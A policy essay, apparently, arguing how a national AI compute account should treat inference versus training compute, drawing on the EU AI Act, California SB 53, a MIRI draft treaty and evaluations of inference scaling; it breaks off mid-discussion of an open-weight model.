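# Counting inference compute in a state's contribution to AI risk

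## What a national compute account measures, and why inference is in dispute

Several groups of researchers have drafted treaties to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Such a treaty would require states to report what they are doing, admit inspectors, and help pay for the checks. One way to divide these duties is in proportion to each state's contribution to the global risk, which means calculating a figure for every state. The obvious basis for that figure is computing power, or "compute". A national compute account would record how much AI computation each state is responsible for.

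The dispute is over whether a national compute account should include inference, the compute used each time someone uses an AI system, as well as the compute used to develop it. The best-known legal limits apply only to development compute. That may be right for a law about individual models, but it is much less clearly right for a measure of how much a whole country adds to AI risk.

### Training and inference

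A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine its output for a given input. Training is computation that sets or changes those weights. It starts with pre-training on a large and varied body of data and continues with post-training, in which developers adjust the model for particular tasks or reward it for good answers. Inference is computation that runs the model to produce outputs without changing the weights, as when a chatbot answers a question. A few activities could count as either, such as generating practice answers during training, so an account needs a rule for classifying them.

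Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Language models process text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. For each token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, so a model with N active parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token at inference. Training uses the same forward calculation, then a backward one that works out how each weight should change and takes about twice as much compute, for a total of about 6N FLOP per token. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, uses the training rule in its usual form, C = 6·N·D, where D is the number of tokens in the training data.

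The word "active" matters because many models use only some of their parameters for any one token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them per token. Both rules leave out some of the work, including the extra compute needed for very long inputs, but they are accurate enough for accounts that measure compute in powers of ten.

Running a model has used as much compute as training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For example, a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If it processed a trillion tokens a day for its users, inference compute would match training compute after 60 days and keep growing for as long as the model stayed in service. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George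 Washington Journal of Law & Technology, a single request uses far less compute than a training run, but the cumulative total for widely used systems can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

### Chips held and computation done

People use "compute" for both the hardware and the work it does. The journal article compares the amount of computation, measured in FLOP, to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is then the car's speed, and a country's compute stock, meaning the AI chips installed there, is its fleet of cars.

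Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after a widely used Nvidia chip. A chip's value in H100e is its peak rate on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's peak rate, which is 1,979 teraFLOP/s, or nearly two thousand trillion operations a second. Real workloads run well below the peak. At half the peak rate, a stock of 100,000 H100e performs about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, enough to train the invented model about 260 times, or to train it once and use it to answer questions for the rest of the year.

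A state's stock of chips is the same whether they are used for training or inference. A national compute account could record the chips a state holds, the total computation done on them, or that computation divided by purpose. Only the last requires anyone to distinguish training from inference. Recording only the chips would settle the dispute over inference by default, because a chip that serves a chatbot all year would count the same as one that trains new models, without anyone having argued that it should.

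### Why scale duties to compute

The case for scaling duties rests mostly on fairness and effort. Inspection is intrusive and costs money, and a state with no large data centre has little to inspect. A state with a great many has more to hide and could do more harm if it cheated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty, applies this reasoning to data centres, though not to countries. It suggests closer monitoring of large data centres that developers once used to train the most advanced models, since those sites could contribute most to forbidden training. The draft comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in the United States.

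Their draft also shows a limit to this reasoning. They want to prevent superintelligence, by which they mean AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and they hold that building it anywhere would endanger everyone. A ban with that purpose can hardly be stricter for big states than for small ones. Scaling makes sense for burdens that come in degrees, such as fees, reporting and the number of inspections.

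*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that favour using compute as the yardstick. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Access to chips can be restricted, which is much harder with data, algorithms or finished models. Computing power is also easy to quantify, and its supply chain is concentrated. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and a single company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that production depends on. They also think a site with more than 100,000 H100e is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with about 10,000. All four properties hold for chips that run models as well as for chips that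 train them, so they give no reason to leave inference out.

Compute remains an imperfect proxy for risk. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. This is a serious problem for a fixed legal limit, because the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model every year. It is less of a problem for an account of national shares. If algorithms improve at the same pace in every state, the shares stay the same, and they are misleading only when some states have much better algorithms than others.

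### The rules that exist count training

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which puts it in the class of models "with systemic risk" (consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page). The European Commission can also place a model in that class by its own decision, and can amend the threshold as technology changes.

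California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online archive of AI legislation, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Inference by the finished model does not count toward the threshold, even though the law also addresses risks from running models. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers the use and deployment of a model as well as its development, and large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models.

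A threshold on training compute works as a filter. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues for using it because developers can estimate training compute before they begin, regulators can verify it afterwards, and it tracks a model's general ability well enough to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. By contrast, nobody knows in advance how many people will use a model. The paper states explicitly that crossing the threshold should trigger scrutiny and should not serve as a full measurement of risk.

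Treaty drafts follow the same pattern with lower thresholds. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered an early draft of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) focuses on mechanisms for stopping training runs above a critical size. A review of the field, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), finds that proposals for international agreements generally favour lower thresholds than legislation does. Consistent with that finding, the MIRI draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold). Developers would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10^24 FLOP. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, mainly to prevent substantial upgrades to existing powerful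 models.

The last column of the table shows how long a modest cluster of 1,000 H100e, running at half its peak rate, would take to reach each limit.

| Rule | Training compute | What happens above the line | Time on 1,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and reporting duties for the developer | about 3.2 years |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Presumption of high impact capabilities | about 117 days |
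| MIRI draft, Strict Threshold | 10^24 | Ban | about 12 days |
| MIRI draft, post-training limit | 10^23 | Ban | about 28 hours |
| MIRI draft, Monitored Threshold | 10^22 | Prior report, approval and monitoring | about 3 hours |

### How the MIRI draft treats chips that only run models

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, and they define FLOP in their draft agreement as a measure of training and post-training, so no amount of inference can breach their thresholds. Article V, however, requires every state to place all clusters of more than 16 H100e in declared, monitored facilities, whatever the owners use them for. (The draft takes the H100's 16-bit rate of 989 teraFLOP/s as its unit, which is half the 8-bit rate. Using the 8-bit rate instead would give the same count for any chip that also doubles its speed at 8 bits.) Sixteen H100s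 cost about $500,000 in 2025, and the team estimates that they would need a week to reach the Monitored Threshold and two years to reach the Strict one.

Inference is permitted inside those facilities. The team sees legitimate reasons to keep existing services such as ChatGPT running, and Article VII sets out ways to do so while preventing training. One is to limit the bandwidth between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections than inference, so chips on slow cables can run models but cannot usefully train large ones. If inspectors cannot get sufficient assurance by any method, the chips must be switched off. A chip that only runs models therefore counts fully towards what a state must declare and open to inspection, but its output is not counted.

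The team writes that controls must extend to inference as well as training once somebody has trained a model that could cause catastrophe merely by running. They say the same of a model able to automate a substantial part of AI research, because it could find more efficient algorithms that make up for limits on hardware. Their draft leaves inference free because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. The field moves fast, so anybody drawing up an account today has to make that judgement afresh. The team also admits to a practical motive, which is that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work.

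None of these provisions calculates a state's contribution to risk from its compute. The European and Californian rules apply to a model and its developer. Articles I to VII of the MIRI draft hold every party to the same thresholds. The draft provides for a scale of payments to the treaty's budget, but only among the members of its Executive Council, at first the United States and China. They would set the scale themselves, and the draft states no link between it and compute. A formula that combines a state's training and inference compute has to be built on top of these texts, since none of them contains one.

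Counting inference compute has been proposed before, but for models rather than countries. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which defends thresholds and discusses OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, suggested that regulators could also count reinforcement learning or even inference compute. Reasoning models use extra inference compute on a problem before they answer, so a developer can get better results without more training. Ruiloba Portilla, who wrote his study as a fellow at MIRI, examined whether this undermines the institute's thresholds and concluded that they remain useful but need monitoring.

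If a national account counts only training compute, a state that trains nothing but runs millions of copies of a powerful model licensed from abroad is recorded as adding no global risk. That may be correct. If training already fixes how dangerous a model is, counting its use only penalises states whose people find AI helpful. Whoever draws up the account therefore has to ask whether inference adds risk that training compute misses. If it does, they also have to ask whether anyone can measure it separately from training, since the same chips can do both and the state may have reasons to misreport the split.

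## Deciding which computation is training and which is inference

A state cannot report training and inference compute separately without a rule for telling them apart. A pre-training run is clearly training, and a chatbot answering a customer is clearly inference. Computation inside AI companies is harder to classify, because much of the work of making a new model consists of running an old one. For example, a company might have a model write a thousand solutions to a mathematics problem, keep the correct ones and train on those. Writing the solutions is by definition inference, because it changes no weights, but the company does it only in order to train.

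### Three tests

The simplest test is whether the weights change. An engineer can apply it without knowing why anyone ran the program, because only training includes the backward calculation that adjusts the weights. MIRI's draft treaty defines a training run this way. The drawback is that the test counts the thousand solutions as inference, along with everything else a developer generates while developing a new model.

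Another test counts a computation as training if someone ran it to make or improve a model, which would include the thousand solutions. But purposes are harder to check than weights, and they can change. A company may answer a customer's question today and train on the conversation next month. The sensible fix is to classify each computation by its main purpose when it runs, so the answer remains inference and only the later run counts as training.

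Another option is to classify computation by who receives the output. This separates a developer's internal use from its sales, which are recorded in invoices. However, this test cannot identify training on its own, because a new model and an internal memo generated by inference may both stay inside the company.

The table applies the tests to seven activities that are hard to classify. Synthetic data is training data that a model generated. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually larger.

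| Activity | Do weights change? | What is it for? | Who receives the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts in reinforcement learning | No | Making a model | The developer |
| Generating synthetic data | No | Making a model | The developer |
| Running a teacher model for distillation | No | Making a model | The student's developer |
| Evaluations | No | Checking a model | The developer or outside testers |
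| Research experiments | Usually | Learning how to make models | The developer |
| Fine-tuning by customers | Yes | Adapting a model | The customer |
| Agents that do AI research | No, though they may start training runs | Learning how to make models | The developer |

### How much of reinforcement learning is inference

Rollouts can use a lot of compute, and whether that compute counts as training or inference can depend on the choice of test. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and each attempt is a rollout. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer then changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

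For a model with N active parameters, generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on one takes about 6N. Suppose the developer generates k rollouts for each one it trains on, all of the same length. For every token of training there are then 2kN FLOP of inference and 6N FLOP of training, so the inference share is

2k / (2k + 6).

If the developer generates k rollouts for each one it keeps, inference is roughly 25 per cent of the FLOP at k = 1, 57 per cent at k = 4 and 77 per cent at k = 10. If a second model of the same size has to read and score every rollout, the share at k = 4 rises to 73 per cent. If the developer uses no scorer and trains twice on each rollout it keeps, the share at k = 4 falls to 40 per cent.

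The share of chip-hours can be higher still. One way to estimate training compute, according to the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, is to multiply the number of chips by the time they run, their peak rate and their utilisation, which is the percentage of the peak they reach. A job with lower utilisation therefore needs more chip-hours for the same FLOP.

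Generating text tends to have low utilisation because a model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the weights from memory while its arithmetic units sit idle. In training, the whole text already exists, so the chip can process all of its tokens together. Developers narrow the gap by generating many rollouts at once, but some rollouts run much longer than others and leave chips idle at the end. With invented figures of 40 per cent of peak for training and 10 per cent for generation, inference would take up 84 per cent of the chip-hours at k = 4 and 57 per cent at k = 1. A state that reported in chip-hours would therefore show a much larger share of inference than one that reported the same work in FLOP.

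This distinction matters mainly because reinforcement learning is no longer a small part of development. In an article with policy writers from Google DeepMind, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when lawmakers drafted the EU's AI Act. For R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, they estimated that reinforcement learning used about one-fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

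xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, apparently went much further. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, repeats a report by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord puts the post-training at about 10^26 FLOP. His account is second-hand and does not separate the rollouts from the weight updates. If the report is right and includes both, then at k = 4 about 29 per cent of the compute that went into Grok 4 was inference.

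The share may well have risen since, but not at the pace Epoch AI reported at the time, when compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, or at least 250-fold a year. Once reinforcement learning takes up half of a developer's training compute, it can grow only about as fast as the total.

### Inference during training and inference at deployment

Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, distinguishes inference at deployment from inference during training. At deployment, a company runs inference to serve a request, and it can use more inference to give a better answer. During training, developers use extra inference to get better work out of a model and then train a model on the results. The computation may be identical in both cases, and the distinction is a version of the purpose test because it depends on whether anybody trains on the output.

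The clearest use of inference during training is to generate synthetic data. A developer can have a reasoning model write many proofs and computer programs, test them, and add the best to the data for the next pre-training run. Ord thinks something similar may work for essays if the developer has a model edit them heavily and judge the results. He cites reports that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on data from many runs of its predecessor, o1. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data took about 25 per cent of the pre-training compute budget for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, though it calls this a relatively extreme case.

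On its own, Ord finds this use "not so interesting" for governance, because its main effect is to let developers resume scaling up pre-training. He is more concerned about a loop known as iterated distillation and amplification. His example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which learned as follows:

1. A neural network looks at a board position and gives two outputs: which moves a skilled player would be likely to choose, and how likely the player to move is to win. It starts with random weights, so at first both are worthless.
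2. Two copies of the network play 25,000 games against each other with the help of Monte Carlo Tree Search, a procedure that explores possible continuations. The search consults the network thousands of times, and it finds better moves than the network would pick at a glance. This is amplification, and all of it is inference.
3. Training then brings the network's immediate choices closer to the moves the search selected, and its estimates of winning closer to the real results of the games. This is distillation. The new network is weaker than the old one with search, but stronger than the old one without it.
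4. The new network takes the place of the old one, and the cycle starts again.

Within 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 cycles by Ord's count, it reached 5,185 on the Elo scale of playing strength, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without any search, the final network still reached 3,055, about the level of a professional.

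AlphaGo Zero is also a good argument against relying on the weight test. Suppose the search ran the network 1,000 times for each position, and training then used each position once. By the rollout formula, with k = 1,000, inference would be 99.7 per cent of the FLOP. An account based only on weight changes would therefore record almost no training, even though the project's purpose was to train a superhuman player from scratch.

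Ord says it is "not at all clear" whether language models can improve in the same way. Progress might level off after a few cycles, or each cycle might need a larger model than the last. The method might need too many cycles, or each cycle might take too long. Engineers might need years to get past the obstacles. The method might also work only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, much as the rules of Go determine who has won. He adds that, as of October 2025, nobody had seen a company make the method work for language models, which he takes as a reason for caution.

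Ruiloba Portilla returned to the question in August 2026 and found the preconditions for the loop in place. The loop needs cheap inference, and the cost of running models through one standard set of tests had been falling by a median factor of 73 a year. Relative to the size that would make best use of their training compute, models were also shrinking by roughly half every 15 months, which makes them cheaper to run. He concedes that his data cannot show whether any company is running the loop. I would expect both trends from companies with many paying customers anyway, so they are weak evidence that the loop is running.

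Inference in the loop can be counted as part of model development before anyone knows whether the loop works, because the developer uses the compute to try to make a model either way.

### What the law already counts

European law largely uses the purpose test. According to Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the AI Act, cumulative training compute covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as synthetic data generation. The European Commission reads this as a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities.

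The EU guidelines explicitly count the compute used to generate data that is later discarded. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the provider needed all of them to find the ten. In the rollout formula, k = 10. The guidelines don't list rollouts, but rollouts fit their description of what counts, and Ord also takes the EU threshold to include inference during training.

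Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt, since a provider may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. A company that published the data it generated would apparently not have to count the compute used to generate it.

The Commission also lets providers leave out:

- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), provided they are purely diagnostic;
- exploratory research, and failed experiments in generating data, where the only benefit is what people learned;
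- the training of a teacher model used in distillation;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score rollouts.

All this applies to the 10^25 FLOP threshold for models with systemic risk. For other general-purpose models the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which is close to the weight test. The compute used to generate synthetic data can therefore count under one definition but not the other.

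*California SB 53* (2025) is much less detailed. Its threshold counts reinforcement learning, but the law does not specify whether that includes generating the rollouts, and it does not mention synthetic data. The recipient test does appear in the law's definition of "deploy", which means making a model available to a third party, unless the third party's main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Lending a model to outside testers is therefore not deployment.

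Distillation uses compute to train a teacher model, run it to produce outputs, and train a student model. Epoch AI's main complaint is that policies typically count only the compute used to train the student, although the teacher largely determines what the student can learn. Its example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and needed only 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI makes the same complaint about reward models.

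The European guidelines partly answer this. If a teacher model's outputs are used as private synthetic data, the compute that generated them counts. The compute used to train the teacher does not, but if the same company makes both models, the Commission treats distillation as a further stage in a single model's lifecycle. It is therefore not clear that a company can avoid its duties by distilling a regulated model into a smaller one.

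In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) recommend that regulators account for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer builds on an existing model.

I think the complaint about leaving out the teacher's compute is right for models but mostly wrong for countries. A threshold applies to one model at a time, so leaving out the teacher makes the student look less capable than it is. A national account adds up all the computation a state is responsible for, so it already includes the teacher's training. Adding that compute again for each student would count the same FLOP several times. The undercount remains only when the teacher belonged to a developer in another country.

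Fine-tuning by customers shows the same difference. The Commission generally treats a customer who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that fine-tuning should count towards the compute threshold in a US executive order, since rescinded, once it exceeded 15 per cent of the original compute. These cut-offs help decide who has legal duties, but they don't help in adding up total compute. If 100 customers each fine-tune a model with 1 per cent of its original compute, together they use as much as its developer did, but none of them reaches either cut-off.

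### Three categories for a national account

Dividing computation into training and inference is too coarse. Rollouts don't fit well in either category, and a company's own research agents are grouped with a public chatbot. Three categories work better. They do not come from the AI Act, SB 53 or the MIRI draft, although SB 53 imposes some separate duties on the internal use of models.

**Development compute** is all the compute used to make models, covering experiments, pre-training, post-training and the inference done as part of them. **Internal inference** is a developer running its own models for its own work, including AI research. **External inference** is running models for customers and the public.

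Computation counts as development compute if its purpose is to train a model, produce material for training one, or carry out a developer's experiments and tests. All other computation is inference, which is internal or external depending on who receives the output. A bank that runs an openly published model for its own staff is doing external inference, because the bank is not the model's developer.

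| Activity | Does it count towards the EU's 10^25 threshold? | Category in a national account |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Yes, on a natural reading | Development compute |
| Generating synthetic data | Yes, unless the data is public | Development compute |
| Running a teacher model | Yes, if the outputs are private training data | Development compute |
| A developer's own evaluations | No, if purely diagnostic | Development compute |
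| Research experiments | No, if people only learn from them | Development compute |
| Fine-tuning by customers | Separate test: one-third of the original compute | Development compute |
| Agents that do AI research | Unclear | Internal inference, plus development compute for any training they start |

Experiments and evaluations are on the list because a national account measures how much compute a state puts into making models, so nobody has to work out which experiment helped which model. However, counting evaluations gives developers a small reason to test less, so a state could list evaluations on a separate line that a counting rule can exempt.

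Some internal work exists only to serve customers, such as using a model to screen their requests before a chatbot answers. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for a process that is essential to a product or service for others. By the same reasoning, the screening counts as external inference.

Research agents are the hardest case. Under a strict purpose test, an agent that designs a better training method is helping to make models, so its compute counts as development. The Commission's exclusion of exploratory research may not apply, because it covers compute that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans", and here an agent may learn the lesson and rewrite the training code. But the agents produce code and ideas, much as the company's human researchers do, and whether their work adds enough risk to deserve special weight is an empirical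 question. A practical reason to record their compute as internal inference is that counting it as development would prejudge the answer and hide the agents' share.

When a model's output goes into training, the compute used to produce it has to count as development compute, even if the developer describes the model as a research agent. Otherwise, a state that wanted to report less development could relabel its data generation as research. Epoch AI notes that the developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used models to generate entire practice environments for post-training, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Under this rule, the compute used to generate those environments is development compute.

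## Deciding whether inference-time reasoning adds risk that training compute misses

The argument for counting inference-time reasoning, the extra inference a model spends on a task before it answers, has three steps:

1. A model that spends more inference on a task can do harder tasks.
2. More capable AI is more dangerous.
3. So a state that trains small models and runs them hard adds more risk than its training compute suggests.

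In the best-known example, Ord writes that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference compute and perform at the level of a model trained with 10^27. If two states had one of these models each, counting only training compute would put them a factor of 1,000 apart even though their AI was equally capable. The figures are illustrative, not measured, but they roughly fit a rule of thumb in the first version of his essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Under that rule, each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, so four such increases would make a 10^24 model perform like one trained with about 10^26.8 FLOP.

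Ord cautions that current techniques often reach a plateau that no amount of extra compute can overcome, and that getting past it takes substantial research. Someone who gave a model of GPT-4's level 100,000 times the usual inference compute might waste most of it. But he also cites OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times more compute than the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. On the ARC-AGI puzzle test in December 2024, o3 scored 76 to 88 per cent, while o1-mini and an early version of o1 scored 8 to 13 per cent. These models also had different training, so the comparison doesn't establish how much of the gain came from inference.

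### How much inference can replace training

The first careful estimates of how far inference compute can replace training compute are older than today's reasoning models. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) covers five techniques, including searching through possible moves in a game, sampling many answers and keeping the best, and asking a model to reason step by step. It estimates how much a developer could reduce training compute, relative to models such as GPT-4, by using more compute for each inference.

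| Kind of task | Extra compute per inference | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks that involve sequential reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks where checking an answer is cheap and failed attempts cost little | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

They had seen the rates in the last row only in coding problems and formal mathematics, where a computer can reject thousands of wrong answers. Each technique also worked only over a limited range. When answers were hard to check, repeated sampling could reduce training compute by at most a factor of ten, which took about 28 times as much inference compute. They expected combinations of techniques to reduce training compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, so Ord's example is at the top of their range.

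In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla studied newer models. He matched scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. His main analysis covers four tests: GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents. He sorted the results into bands by training compute and by tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each combination.

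Scores rose with the number of tokens, but by smaller and smaller amounts, and past a certain point more tokens brought no gain. He found diminishing returns among the models released in every half-year, although newer models could usually use more tokens before their scores peaked. Models with more training compute also scored higher with the same number of tokens. He concludes that training compute still limits what inference can achieve, which somewhat weakens Ord's example.

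This calls for caution. Models with more training compute may also be newer and have better algorithms, so sorting by compute does not isolate its effect. For most closed models, the training figures are outside estimates. Ruiloba Portilla also notes that his data leaves out repeated sampling with filtering, the technique for which Villalobos and Atkinson found the widest range.

His central figure also needs correcting. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, models in the band around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models in the band around 10^25 needed 111,300. He gives the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the ratio is 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Because each band covers a factor of about three in training compute, the two groups' training compute could differ by anywhere from threefold to thirtyfold.

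A smaller model also uses less computation per token, so the gap in tokens overstates the gap in FLOP. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard result that the best size for a model grows with roughly the square root of its training compute. Ten times the training compute then means about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times as much computation per token. So although the smaller model needs 14 times as many tokens, it needs only about 4.5 times as many FLOP. Real models can depart from this rule. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had nine times the training compute of gpt-oss-20b but has only 1.4 times the active parameters (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion). At that ratio of parameters, 14 times as many tokens would take about ten times as many FLOP.

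Both corrections strengthen Ord's argument. Replacing a factor of ten in training seems to take five to ten times the inference, which is at or below the bottom of the range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave for most language tasks. If every further factor of ten also took 14 times as many tokens, Ord's thousandfold jump would take about 3,000 times as many, fewer than he assumed. One step on one test is not enough evidence to assume three. But the extra inference needed for each step is not prohibitive, so the objection to his example has to be that models plateau before they get that far.

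The two gpt-oss models offer a cleaner comparison because OpenAI released them on the same day. The larger one scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one did. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that larger models make better use of extra inference on harder tests. Each gain is estimated from only two settings, low and high reasoning effort, so the exact ratios are unreliable. But if the pattern is real, giving a small model more inference compute works least well on the difficult tasks that matter most for risk.

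Developers can also plan for heavy inference before they train. Roberts and colleagues fitted scaling laws to 106 small models and found that a developer who expects to sample a model many times should train a much smaller one on much more data. This uses the same training compute, but each sample takes less compute to generate. If the finding holds for large models, two states could report identical training compute while one of them has models that need far less compute for heavy sampling. It may not hold, since the models studied all had fewer than a billion parameters and the eight tasks were simple.

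### Plateaus come later on long tasks

Most of the questions in Ruiloba Portilla's data have short answers. Even the weaker models completed GPQA Diamond using 1.6 million tokens, whereas a single attempt at a hard hacking task can take tens of millions. Much of the evidence on such tasks comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven tests with 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. When a model's working memory filled up, software replaced the earlier steps with a summary so the model could continue. On most of the tests, the model could submit another answer after a wrong one. The researchers treated a model as having levelled off if its score was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold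 increase in tokens.

| Test | Largest budget per attempt (tokens) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 10 million | All six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | Mixed; 0.3 points gained beyond the usual 16 million |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | Mixed; 11.7 points gained beyond the usual 1 million |
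| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | Mixed; 11.9 points gained beyond the usual 64,000 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 10 million | All six models still improving |
| Capture the flag (short hacking tasks) | 50 million | All ten models still improving |
| The Last Ones (attack on a simulated company network) | 100 million | Three of five models still improving |

The mathematics result is based on only twelve problems. The team also deliberately used simple methods, so the plateaus might come later with more elaborate ones. None of the models is newer than April 2026.

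Models can keep improving with more tokens even as returns diminish. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, success rates rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled, so going from 25 million to 50 million tokens helped about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million. Each extra token added less than the one before, as in Ruiloba Portilla's data, but recent models kept improving up to the largest budget. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

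AISI's later *More compute, more capability* offers an explanation. It reports that the tokens a model needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. An expert would take about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, and no model finished it on fewer than 30 million tokens. A larger token budget also makes models appear more capable. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of hacking task that the leading models could complete 80 per cent of the time rose from roughly two hours to 14.

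The first step of the argument therefore holds for hacking, at least up to the budgets tested, and fails for the medical questions. AISI mentions evidence from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, that the same scaling may not hold for all software engineering. The second step is also uncertain, because the simulated networks have no active defenders, and a model that gets through one might fail against a well-protected company. Still, a sevenfold increase in the length of attack a model can carry out seems relevant to risk.

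### Whether a weaker model catches up

When a state trains small models, training compute understates its contribution to risk only if extra inference compute lets those models match larger ones. Improvement with more tokens is not enough, because the larger models improve too.

In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi offers DeepSeek-R1 as a case where this happened. The model took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, well below the European threshold of 10^25, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. But o1 is also a reasoning model, so the match does not show that extra inference made up for less training. DeepSeek may simply have trained its model more efficiently.

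Ansari (2026) goes further in *Beyond Training*, calling the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 with repeated sampling or longer reasoning, but gives no measurement to support this hundredfold reduction. Training compute clearly does not determine capability on its own, but that leaves open how much of the difference is due to inference and how much to better algorithms and data.

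AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is more directly relevant. AISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that anyone can download. Zhipu has far less compute than its American rivals. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in one year than Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined.

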